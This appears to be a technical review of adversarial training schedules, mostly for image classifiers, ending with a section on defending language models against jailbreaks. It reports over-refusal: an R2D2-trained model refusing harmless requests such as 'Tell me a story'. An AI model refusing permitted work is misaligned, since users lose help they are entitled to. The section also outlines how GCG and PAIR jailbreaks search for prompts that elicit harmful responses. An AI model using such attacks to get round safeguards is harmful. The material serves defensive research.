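‖gradient at θ₁ − gradient at θ₂‖ ≤ A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

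The constant A describes how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters, and B describes how quickly it changes with the input. The term 2εB does not shrink as the two sets of parameters approach each other, so gradient descent may keep oscillating instead of converging.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. During the first 2,000 updates, models trained at larger budgets had smaller gradients, and they moved away from their starting parameters and reduced their training error more slowly. In narrow networks at large budgets, a whole layer could stop responding to its input, so that the classifier gave the same output for every image. During the last 2,000 updates, larger budgets instead produced larger gradients. A warm-up can help with the slow start, but the large gradients at the end come from the full-budget loss, which a warmed-up model is eventually trained on too.

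Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, gave another reason to start with a small perturbation budget, ε. An input's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. Lowering the worst-case loss raises a lower bound on the margin as long as ε does not exceed the margin. With a larger ε, it raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. Margins are close to zero at the start of training, so a large ε exceeds nearly all of them. In one run with a constant L2 budget of 2.5, 37.8 per cent of the sampled training images still had margins below 0.05 at the end.

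Constant-budget training can fail completely when the budget is large. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that it failed to reduce the training loss on MNIST when ε was above about 0.35. Changing the network, the optimiser, the learning rate or the attack settings made little difference. The point of failure depends on the set-up, however, because the MNIST network in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* did learn at a constant ε of 0.4, with a clean error of 1.56 per cent. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, constant-budget training works, so a warm-up could at most fix a slow start or a poor final solution.

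### Training from scratch with a rising budget

Several studies of networks trained from scratch have compared a rising budget with a constant one. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested warm-ups of 10, 15 and 20 epochs in a 110-epoch CIFAR-10 run. Ding and colleagues raised ε from zero over 50 epochs, a method they call PGD with linear scaling.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Unlike convolutional networks, these models have few built-in assumptions about images. A small transformer made little progress in its first few epochs of adversarial training, so Debenedetti and colleagues added a warm-up.

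The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing a constant budget with one that rises linearly to the same maximum. The studies measured robust accuracy at the training budget but used different attacks.

| Source | Network or data | ε | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* | LeNet, MNIST | 0.4 | +0.50 | +1.27 |
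| *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* | VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | +4.69 | +0.44 |
| *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | +0.07 | +1.57 |
| Pang and colleagues, 20 epochs | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | +0.49 | −0.28 |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | +1.82 | −1.01 |
| Ding and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 24/255 | +47.46 | −0.03 |
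| Debenedetti and colleagues, 20 epochs | Small transformer, 100 ImageNet classes | 4/255 | +7.64 | +4.40 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 10 epochs | Larger transformer, full ImageNet | 4/255 | +0.30 | +0.66 |

The two ResNet-18 results differ, probably because the researchers used different rules to choose which model to test. Pang and colleagues tested the saved model with the highest accuracy under PGD. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* tested the final model after 200 epochs, by which time robust accuracy on test data has often declined. Its constant-budget model was only about 43 per cent robust, compared with 48.5 per cent for Pang and colleagues' model under AutoAttack. The warm-up may therefore have reduced a late decline that stopping early would also have prevented.

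Pang and colleagues also showed that other settings can easily hide or imitate such effects. A slight change in the penalty on large weights changed robust accuracy by more than seven points, many times the effect of any warm-up they tried.

VGG, an older convolutional design, gained mostly in clean accuracy. The gain was larger with the periodic schedule and its three-model ensemble, where adding a restarted linear rise in ε lowered clean error from 28.3 to 21.9 per cent and robust error from 55.5 to 54.3 per cent. On MNIST, warming up ε also made training less sensitive to the learning rate, speeding it up at low rates and preventing divergence at high ones. Warming up the learning rate instead did not have the same benefit.

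When Ding and colleagues trained a model at a constant 24/255, its clean accuracy was 10.9 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. With a budget that rose to 24/255, clean accuracy was 58.4 per cent, and accuracy against attacks at 8/255 was 41.1 per cent. But against attacks at 24/255, the two models scored 9.66 and 9.69 per cent, so the rising budget improved clean accuracy without making the model robust at the intended budget. For a developer who needed robustness at 8/255, training at 8/255 would have been the better choice, since it gave 85.1 per cent clean accuracy and 46.5 per cent robust accuracy.

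Debenedetti and colleagues obtained the largest gains in clean and robust accuracy together, but mostly on the smaller dataset. In the small transformer, clean accuracy rose from 48.5 per cent without a warm-up to 52.0, 54.6 and 56.1 per cent with warm-ups of 5, 10 and 20 epochs. A 30-epoch warm-up gave no further benefit. On full ImageNet, the model trained with a warm-up correctly labelled 15 more of the 5,000 test images when they were clean and 33 more when they were attacked. Removing heavy data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training images) then raised robust accuracy by 9.4 points, and a stronger penalty on large weights added another 3.0.

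They suggest that an easier start helps networks with few built-in assumptions about images. The small gain on full ImageNet does not contradict this, because the dataset, network size and warm-up length all changed together. However, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, failed to train with heavy augmentation with or without the warm-up.

### What survives the rise

Weak attacks slow early learning less than strong ones, as the gradient measurements on CIFAR-10 showed. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* reports that stronger attacks delay learning of the new task during fine-tuning as well. However, some of what the model learns under weak attacks may become useless later.

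In Tsipras and colleagues' constructed problem, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages the weak features scores 99.9 per cent without an attack and 97.7 per cent at ε = 0.01, better than the strong feature's 95 per cent. The classifier's accuracy falls to 84 per cent at ε = 0.02, 50 per cent at 0.03 and almost zero at 0.06. In this problem, a rising budget would therefore train the model first to rely on the weak features, then to stop relying on them, while a constant budget of 0.06 would favour the strong feature from the start.

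Shaeiri and colleagues tested on real images whether a model's earlier training helps it learn at a larger budget. They took a model trained on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4. It reached 98 per cent clean accuracy and 90 per cent robust accuracy at 0.4. Starting from a model trained on clean images did not work, so training at a moderate budget gave a better starting point for a large budget than clean training did.

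The worst-case loss along a straight line from random starting parameters to the final parameters followed a simple bowl shape at small budgets but not at large ones. When training started from the model trained at ε = 0.3 and moved to 0.4, the loss along the line was again close to a bowl, and the model remained robust at 0.3 along the way. This supports the idea that training at one budget can prepare the model for the next, if the steps in ε are small enough.

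A continuous rise also worked on MNIST. Shaeiri and colleagues raised ε by 0.01 per epoch from zero to 0.4 and got 98 per cent clean and 91 per cent robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they tried linear and exponential schedules with various settings, but the models either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

A single jump in ε worked better on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy. A model trained at 8/255 and then for five epochs at 16/255 had 32 per cent robust accuracy at the larger budget, compared with 18 per cent for a model trained only at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 75 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the other model. Jumping to 32/255 cut clean accuracy to 33 per cent, and robust accuracy at that budget was 16 per cent.

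Some models trained at large budgets appear robust only because the attack used in training is weak. On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues raised a model's training budget from ε = 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image a uniform grey. The model's accuracy was 80 per cent under the attack used in training, 30 per cent under PGD with 1,000 smaller steps, and between 14 and 20 per cent under a stronger version. Their model trained up to 0.4 passed the same tests, so its robustness appears genuine.

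### Full strength at the end

Training at the full budget for only part of the run seems to be enough at ordinary budgets. After a 20-epoch warm-up, Pang and colleagues' model trained for 90 epochs at 8/255 and matched the constant-budget model under AutoAttack to within 0.03 points. At 16/255, Ding and colleagues' rising budget lowered robust accuracy by about one point. These results don't support a very short final stage on CIFAR-10, and the required length probably depends on the budget and the network.

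The argument applies much less well to a ramp within each epoch than to a warm-up over many epochs. A within-epoch ramp reaches the full ε by the end of the first epoch, when the model has hardly begun to learn. With 391 batches per epoch, it would reach it five times within the 2,000 updates in which large budgets slowed learning. The ramp also restarts every epoch, so training has no final stage at the full ε. Good results from a warm-up are therefore not evidence for a within-epoch ramp.

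### Why certified training raises ε

Certified training, which can give a mathematical guarantee of robustness, routinely uses a rising ε. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates ranges of possible values instead of searching for an attack. It replaces each input value x with the range from x − ε to x + ε and calculates the range that each later value in the network could take. Training then lowers the loss at the worst ends of the final ranges. If the correct label still has the highest score there, no change to the input within the budget can change the network's prediction.

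The calculated ranges are much too wide at first. For a weighted sum, the half-width of the output range is

r_out = |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … + |wₙ|rₙ

In a layer with 100 inputs and random weights of 0.1 or −0.1, the positive and negative terms of an ordinary signal largely cancel, so the signal stays roughly the same size. The interval half-widths all add up, however, and grow tenfold. After three such layers, ignoring the activation functions between them, a half-width of 8/255 has grown from 0.031 to about 31, while the signal is still about 1. No real attack could do this much damage, because the calculation assumes that every value takes its worst extreme independently of the others.

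If training started at the full ε, the width of the ranges would dominate the loss, and the model could reduce it most easily by shrinking its weights towards a constant classifier. Starting near zero lets the model learn the task first and then adjust its weights to keep the ranges narrow. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* traces the linear ramp in this method to Gowal and colleagues (2018).

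PGD-based adversarial training avoids this problem because it computes the loss on real altered inputs, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it. Certified training's need for a ramp is therefore weak evidence that ordinary adversarial training needs one.

### A better path or less exposure to attack

Suppose a model trains for 50 epochs while ε rises from 0 to 8/255, then for another 50 at 8/255. During the last 50 epochs, training minimises the same loss as it would with a constant budget. If training always ended at the same solution, the earlier epochs would make no difference. Any benefit must come either from the early epochs leading the parameters towards a better solution or from the model training on weaker attacks over the run as a whole.

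The simpler explanation is that the model trains on weaker attacks, which usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. The schedule would then be unnecessary, because a smaller constant ε can give the same result. Pang and colleagues saw this pattern when they stopped the attack search early during training. In one run, clean accuracy rose by 4.0 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.9. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by only 0.9, so an evaluation with PGD alone would have understated the loss of robustness.

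Ding and colleagues' result at 16/255 fits this explanation closely. Their model trained at a constant 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 85.1 per cent and an accuracy of 12.3 per cent against attacks at 16/255. The model trained at a constant 16/255 had 68.9 and 22.7 per cent, and the rising-budget model had 70.7 and 21.7 per cent. A straight line between the two constant-budget models gives a robust accuracy of 21.6 per cent at the rising-budget model's clean accuracy, so a constant budget slightly below 16/255 would probably have done just as well.

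Gains in both clean and robust accuracy, as in the small transformer, look more like the effect of a better path, but lower exposure could also produce them if the constant budget was too strong for the network. In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) found that raising the constant budget from 8 to 12 levels had this effect on a network that recognises human actions, reducing both its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy against attacks of 4 and 8 levels.

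Kinfu and Vidal also trained the network with budgets that rose from 0 to 12 levels, fell from 12 to 0, or varied at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean videos and under PGD at three budgets.

| Training budget, in levels | Clean | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 | Attack at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 |
| Constant, 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 |
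| Constant, 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 |
| Random, 0 to 12 | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 |
| Rising, 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Falling, 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 |

If ε changed at a steady rate, the rising and falling runs had the same average budget of 6 levels, so the average budget cannot explain the difference between them. The falling run ended with almost no attacks, so its poor robustness is unsurprising. But its clean accuracy was also 13 points lower than the rising run's, even though it finished on nearly clean videos, which suggests that strong attacks at the start did lasting damage.

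The rising run also beat the runs with constant budgets of 4 and 8 levels under all three attacks, although those runs had higher clean accuracy. Lower average exposure alone is therefore unlikely to explain its robustness. The rising run also did better than the random run on every measure, but that comparison is less fair. Kinfu and Vidal drew a budget more often when it caused a higher loss, so the random run probably trained on stronger attacks.

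The network had learned from more than 650,000 other videos before this training, so strong early attacks may have damaged existing knowledge instead of obstructing new learning. The video results are good evidence that order can matter in a pre-trained network, but they don't show whether it matters in networks trained from scratch.

One could separate the two explanations by training the same network from scratch in five ways. The table gives budgets in levels for a 100-epoch run.

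| Run | Epochs 1 to 50 | Epochs 51 to 100 | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rising | 0 to 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Shuffled | The rising run's budgets in random order | 8 | 6 |
| Falling | 8 to 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Equal average | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Researchers would need to run each budget schedule several times, with a learning rate tuned for that schedule. Every run would need the same number of updates and the same rule for choosing the final model. The researchers would measure clean accuracy, as well as accuracy under AutoAttack at several perturbation budgets.

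If the rising run beat the shuffled and falling runs, the order of the budgets would matter, since all three have the same exposure and the same final stage. If those three tied and all had higher clean accuracy than the constant run, lower exposure or the mixture of budgets would be the better explanation. If the equal-average run matched the rising run on both clean and robust accuracy, a developer could simply train at 6/255. Extending the final stage would be another test, because a gain from lower exposure should fade as the model spends more epochs at 8/255, while a gain from a better training path could last.

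## Rising budgets when fine-tuning a pre-trained model

A rising budget helps most when the model is pre-trained. A developer with few images usually downloads a network trained on a large general collection, replaces its last layer with one for their own categories, and fine-tunes it. Few developers of public networks use adversarial training during pre-training, because it takes a lot of compute. Adversarial fine-tuning must therefore teach the network a new task and robustness at the same time.

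Earlier researchers mostly started from networks that were already robust. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024), Hua trained only the new last layer on attacked inputs before fine-tuning the whole network. The first stage failed badly on an ordinary pre-trained network, and Hua concluded that the method required robust pre-training. In September 2025, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues reported in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that ordinary pre-trained networks can become fairly robust if ε rises during fine-tuning.

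### Thirty settings at two budgets

Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned six networks on each of five small datasets. The networks were the transformers SWIN and ViT, the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, and versions of ViT and ConvNeXt pre-trained with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with captions. The datasets cover 100 aircraft variants (Aircraft), 196 car models (Cars), 200 bird species (CUB), 120 dog breeds (Dogs) and 257 object categories (Caltech). The team ran all 30 combinations of network and dataset at target budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

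Each run lasted 50 epochs and updated all the network's parameters. New attacks were generated for every batch, unlike in the car study's fine-tuning. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with seven steps in training and ten in testing.

The perturbation budget is zero until epoch 12, then rises linearly to its target at epoch 37 and stays there.

Ngnawé and colleagues chose both epochs for their schedule from SWIN on Aircraft, where constant-budget training did worst. When trained without attacks, SWIN reached 90 per cent of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11. With a constant ε, it began to learn at around epoch 37 on average. They used the same two epochs in all 30 settings.

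### Delayed learning of the new task

A pre-trained network's accuracy on a new task rises from the first epoch when it is fine-tuned without attacks, but can stay near chance for much of the run when the attacks use a constant ε. Ngnawé and colleagues counted learning as having started once clean validation accuracy first passed 5 per cent. At a constant 4/255, this happened around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets caused longer delays, and the correlation between the delay and the final loss of clean accuracy was above 90 per cent.

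They suggest that strong attacks at the start distort the pre-trained features that the new task needs, leaving too little time to learn the task. The learning rate makes a late start worse because it follows a cosine curve towards zero. By epoch 30 it has fallen to about a third of its peak, so a network that starts learning then has fewer epochs left and makes smaller updates.

The correlation between delay and final accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two are partly linked by definition. A network that never passes 5 per cent has both the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy. SWIN finished at only 7.7 per cent on Aircraft, so it was unlikely to pass the threshold early. A much longer run at a constant ε would show whether lost time is the main problem.

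The training losses give some further support. When SWIN was fine-tuned on Cars at a constant 4/255, its loss on attacked images hardly fell for 20 epochs, and its loss on clean images was almost the same. Fine-tuning without attacks lowered the clean loss but raised the loss on attacked images. The scheduled run did the same at first, then reduced the loss on attacked images while its clean loss rose only slightly. At around epoch 37, the constant and scheduled runs had similar losses on attacked images, but the scheduled run had a much lower clean loss. Ngnawé and colleagues infer that the schedule leads to a different local minimum, a solution that small parameter changes cannot improve.

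### Where the schedule helped and where it cost robustness

The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at the target budget, in per cent. Each figure is an average over the six networks.

| Dataset | Constant 4/255 | Rising to 4/255 | Constant 8/255 | Rising to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4 / 3.5 | 69.2 / 29.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 64.8 / 20.5 |
| Cars | 25.7 / 14.2 | 82.4 / 45.3 | 4.7 / 2.5 | 77.3 / 28.5 |
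| CUB | 47.2 / 23.6 | 77.4 / 34.6 | 19.5 / 5.3 | 70.2 / 17.4 |
| Dogs | 46.0 / 18.8 | 70.8 / 21.5 | 20.0 / 5.7 | 59.0 / 8.6 |
| Caltech | 65.4 / 43.0 | 81.0 / 48.9 | 50.4 / 25.7 | 75.5 / 33.6 |

The biggest improvements came in cases where training had almost completely failed. At 4/255, SWIN's clean accuracy on Aircraft rose from 7.7 to 73.8 per cent, and its robust accuracy rose from 4.8 to 32.0 per cent. For CLIP's ConvNeXt on Cars, clean accuracy rose from 2.8 to 90.9 per cent and robust accuracy from 1.6 to 74.1 per cent.

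Where constant-budget training already worked, the schedule mostly raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy. SWIN on Caltech went from 80.0 per cent clean and 57.2 per cent robust accuracy to 85.4 and 56.4 per cent. The schedule raised clean accuracy in every setting at both budgets, but a constant budget gave better robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 settings at 4/255. Four of the nine were on Dogs, three on Caltech and two on CUB. The largest drop was on Dogs, where ConvNeXt's robust accuracy fell from 31.6 to 26.3 per cent. At 8/255, where constant-budget training failed more often, the schedule gave better robust accuracy in 27 settings according to the published table, although the figure given in the text is 28.

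The gain also shrinks when the new task resembles the pre-training. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, switching from a constant budget of 4/255 to the rising schedule raised SWIN's clean accuracy from 97.2 to 98.6 per cent and its robust accuracy from 85.1 to 85.5 per cent.

Ngnawé and colleagues repeated some of the tests with AutoAttack to check whether APGD had missed errors. SWIN's robust accuracy with the schedule fell only slightly, from 32.0 to 31.4 per cent on Aircraft and from 43.2 to 42.0 per cent on Cars, so the robustness appears genuine.

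Networks with robust pre-training gain less from the schedule and often lose robustness. On Aircraft at 4/255, the schedule raised a robustly pre-trained SWIN's clean accuracy from 74.0 to 77.2 per cent but lowered its robust accuracy from 56.5 to 49.9 per cent. Robustness could instead improve at the larger budget of 8/255. On Cars, the schedule raised the same network's robust accuracy from 31.9 to 39.1 per cent at that budget.

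A robust pre-trained network is still the better choice when one is available. On Aircraft, the ordinary SWIN fine-tuned with the rising schedule nearly matched the clean accuracy of the robust SWIN fine-tuned at a constant ε, but its robust accuracy was more than 24 points lower.

### Expected robustness

To compare networks that trade clean accuracy for robustness, Ngnawé and colleagues introduced expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

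expected robustness = (1/ε_max) × ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_max

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at budget ε, so Acc(0) is clean accuracy. They estimated the integral by attacking each network at every whole intensity level. For a target of 4/255, with A₀ to A₄ as the five accuracies, the estimate is

( ½A₀ + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + ½A₄ ) / 4

By this measure, the schedule won all 60 comparisons with constant ε on ordinary pre-trained networks, including those in which it lost robust accuracy at the target. ViT on Dogs is a clear example at 4/255:

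| Training | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ε | 56.4 | 20.0 | 36.9 |
| Rising ε | 70.7 | 15.7 | 41.6 |

The scheduled network is 14.3 points better on clean images and 4.3 points worse at the full budget. It leads by an average of 4.7 points over the budgets in between.

Which network is better depends on how it will be used. An attacker who may alter an image by four levels has no reason to use only one or two, so the constant-budget network is stronger against that attacker. But if a share q of the images arrive with a full-budget attack and the rest are clean, the scheduled network has the higher overall accuracy as long as q is below 14.3/(14.3 + 4.3), or about 77 per cent. This calculation counts every error equally, which would be a poor assumption if errors on attacked images mattered more.

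### Does the order of the budgets matter?

The scheduled network trained on weaker attacks, which could explain these results as well as some of the from-scratch results. Over epochs 0 to 49, the rising part of the schedule adds up to 0 + 1/25 + 2/25 + … + 24/25 = 12 epochs' worth of the full ε, and the final stage adds 13. The average budget is therefore (12 + 13)/50, or half the target.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested three other ways of varying ε that keep its average about the same. The table gives clean and robust accuracy (%) for SWIN on Cars.

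| Budget during training | Average share of target | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero to epoch 12, then rising to epoch 37 | 0.50 | 84.7 / 43.2 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
| Rising steadily over all 50 epochs | 0.49 | 82.3 / 40.3 | 75.4 / 19.9 |
| Drawn at random for each epoch | About 0.50 | 70.9 / 35.3 | 53.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero to epoch 25, then the full target | 0.50 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
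| Constant | 1 | 60.2 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |

Clean accuracy at the smaller target ranges from 0.8 to 84.7 per cent with the same average budget, so the average alone cannot explain the results.

The abrupt switch did worse than a constant ε. Accuracy dropped sharply when the attacks began and never recovered. A switch at epoch 12 also failed, with 1.9 per cent clean accuracy at 4/255. A switch at epoch 5 reached 64.2 per cent at 4/255 but only 4.2 per cent at 8/255. Learning the task on clean images first is not enough, and the budget has to rise gradually afterwards. The abrupt switch probably failed because clean fine-tuning had made the network more vulnerable, so the first full-strength attacks produced very large losses.

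Kurakin and colleagues' late start on ImageNet caused no such collapse, but their single-step attacks, mostly at small budgets, were much gentler.

The run with random budgets is the fairest test of whether their order matters, since it spreads ε evenly between zero and the target. Ngnawé and colleagues compared it with the rising schedule using three networks on Aircraft, Caltech and Cars at both targets, and the schedule had higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 comparisons. Some of the gaps were very large. On Cars at 4/255, CLIP's ConvNeXt had 8.1 per cent clean and 3.9 per cent robust accuracy with random budgets, compared with 90.9 and 74.1 per cent with the schedule. The gaps on Caltech were often small, and ResNet-50's robust accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points at 4/255.

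A run with randomly drawn budgets almost always includes strong attacks early. The chance that it draws less than half the target budget in each of the first 12 epochs is 1 in 4,096. It also lacks the schedule's final 13 epochs at full ε, which might explain its lower robustness. But weaker attacks at the end should improve clean accuracy, and the random run's clean accuracy was lower too, so damage from strong early attacks better explains that part of the gap.

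Drawing ε uniformly at random trains directly for expected robustness, because it minimises the average loss over all budgets. However, training didn't find a good solution to this objective. On Cars at 4/255, SWIN had an expected robustness of 54.7 per cent with random budgets, against 66.4 per cent with the rising schedule.

A constant budget of half the target would be another useful comparison. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test such networks at the full target, but their results allow a partial comparison. The schedule that rises to 8/255 averages 4/255, and it gave higher clean accuracy than a constant budget of 4/255 in 28 of the 30 settings. In 15 settings, the scheduled network was more accurate under attack at 8/255 than the constant-budget network was at 4/255. SWIN on Aircraft, for instance, scored 22.4 per cent at 8/255 with the schedule and 4.8 per cent at 4/255 with the constant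 budget. A network's accuracy at 8/255 cannot exceed its accuracy at 4/255, so the constant budget could not have matched the schedule at 8/255 in those settings. Which method is more robust at 8/255 in the other 15 is unknown, and 13 of those are on Caltech, CUB and Dogs, where constant-budget training at 4/255 tended to work better.

The timing of the rise in ε affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On Cars at 4/255, SWIN scored 81.1 per cent clean and 48.6 per cent robust when ε rose between epochs 5 and 25, and 84.3 and 24.8 per cent when it rose between epochs 25 and 50. In two other schedules, ε averaged about 38 per cent of the target. Robust accuracy was 39.5 per cent when ε rose between epochs 25 and 37, and 35.8 per cent when it rose from epoch 12 to the end, while clean accuracy differed by less than a point. Time at the full budget therefore seems to matter as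 well as a gentle start. Using validation accuracy to time the rise automatically also prevented the failures, but gave lower expected robustness than the fixed dates.

This is one study, and it appears to have run each setting once. Its paired t-tests found significant differences across the 30 settings, but those settings are not independent because they share six networks and five datasets. The tests also do not measure how much results would vary between repeated runs. The constant-budget results for SWIN on Cars differ between the study's tables. At 8/255, clean accuracy is 13.2 per cent in one table and 6.5 per cent in another. Discrepancies of that size cannot account for gaps of 60 or 70 points, but they make differences of one or two points hard to interpret.

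Tuning may also have affected the results. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights for constant ε, then reused them for the schedule, which should favour constant ε. However, they limited each search to 30 minutes and dropped unpromising trials early. If training with constant ε starts slowly, such a search could reject settings that would have worked later, so better tuning might make some of the failed runs succeed.

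The experiments are good evidence that the order of the perturbation budgets matters when an ordinary pre-trained network must learn an unfamiliar image task in 50 epochs. They provide much less evidence about training from scratch, where there are no pre-trained features for early attacks to damage.

### A 2026 adoption of the ramp

Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, applied a rising budget to networks that work out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar image in a database of known locations. Citing Ngnawé and colleagues, they trained for one epoch without attacks, then raised ε from a tenth of its target to its full value over five epochs. The released networks could already recognise places, so the gradual increase had to preserve that ability rather than help them learn a new one.

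Kira and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with their own method, which also keeps the network's description of an attacked photograph close to the original network's description of the clean one. Both methods raised the perturbation budget on the same schedule, so the comparison does not test the effect of raising it. The researchers measured the share of photographs whose top match came from the right place, and allowed a loss of at most five points on clean validation photographs. Plain adversarial training never produced a usable network within that limit, which shows that a rising budget can be insufficient. Their own method raised the share under attack from zero to 47.3 per cent on one network and 55.3 per cent on the other.

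## Fresh attacks in the training of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. To defend against jailbreaks, a developer can repeatedly attack the current model and train it to respond correctly, as with images. The attack takes far longer to compute for text because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount.

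### What one prompt search costs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that splitting text into tokens is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient back to the text. A small step along the gradient from one token's embedding usually ends at a point that is not the embedding of any token.

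Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack in many of these studies, adds a string of tokens to a request and searches for token swaps that make a harmful response more likely. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put the time for this search at 20 minutes per prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics card. On the same type of card, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, updated a model of similar size in 3.2 seconds per batch, including a ten-step attack on the embeddings. One GCG search therefore takes about as long as 375 of these updates.

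GCG also needs far more forward passes through the model than the embedding attack, which takes ten forward and ten backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for five steps of GCG, or 513 forward passes per step. A full attack in *MixAT* (2025), a later paper on defences, runs for 500 steps, or about 256,500 forward passes per prompt at that rate.

Text also has no equivalent of a small L-infinity budget. Adding "not" changes one token and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a translation changes every token and keeps the meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that a defence against jailbreaks does not need such a limit, because the model should avoid harmful content whatever the prompt. An attacking prompt therefore need not mean the same as the original.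 But a model that learns to refuse too broadly will also refuse harmless requests. This over-refusal is the main way in which adversarial training makes language models less useful.

### A pool of attacking prompts

Mazeika and colleagues made text attacks affordable with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which keeps a pool of 180 attacking prompts and improves a few of them at a time. Each update has four steps:

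1. The program draws eight prompts from the pool.
2. It runs five steps of GCG on each prompt against the current model and returns the improved prompts to the pool.
3. It computes the loss on those prompts, plus an ordinary loss on normal conversations.
4. It updates the model's parameters.

Every 50 updates, the program also resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The loss has three terms:

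Loss = −log P(refusal | attacked prompt) − log( 1 − P(harmful response | attacked prompt) ) − log P(normal response | normal prompt)

The first term trains the model towards a fixed refusal, and the second trains it away from the harmful response. The third helps preserve the model's performance on ordinary inputs, as clean images do in a mixed batch. Without it, a model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

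Mazeika and colleagues trained for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight A100 cards, or 128 card-hours. Full searches for eight prompts at every update would have taken about 1,333 card-hours for the attacks alone. Their method uses less compute but produces weaker attacks, because each prompt comes up only about once every 22 updates. Even a prompt that was never reset would get only about 110 search steps over the whole run.

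R2D2 worked well against GCG, the attack it trained on. GCG succeeded on 5.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 31.8 per cent against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

The model also refused many harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it would not answer "Tell me a story" but would answer the same request phrased politely, and that polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests. It had apparently learned to refuse requests with the same grammar as the training prompts. In the *MixAT* tests, the R2D2 model answered 33.6 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of 250 written to detect over-refusal, while the undefended model, Zephyr-7B, answered 98.8 per cent.

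MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that is a standard test of knowledge, would not have revealed this, since the two models scored 56.1 and 56.2 per cent. Evaluators usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation, and Xhonneux and colleagues warn that a model can look useful on the exam while refusing most requests in an actual chat.

### Attacks on embeddings

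Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search altogether. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token i in a harmful prompt, within the budget

‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

Embeddings are ordinary numbers, so the program can run ten steps of a gradient attack on every prompt in every batch. The attack is targeted, meaning it makes a particular harmful response more likely instead of only raising the loss on the correct one. The update then trains the model to refuse under that perturbation, with normal conversations mixed in as before. Xhonneux and colleagues penalise log P(harmful response) directly. Because it can fall without limit, they largely switch off the penalty once the value falls below a cut-off.

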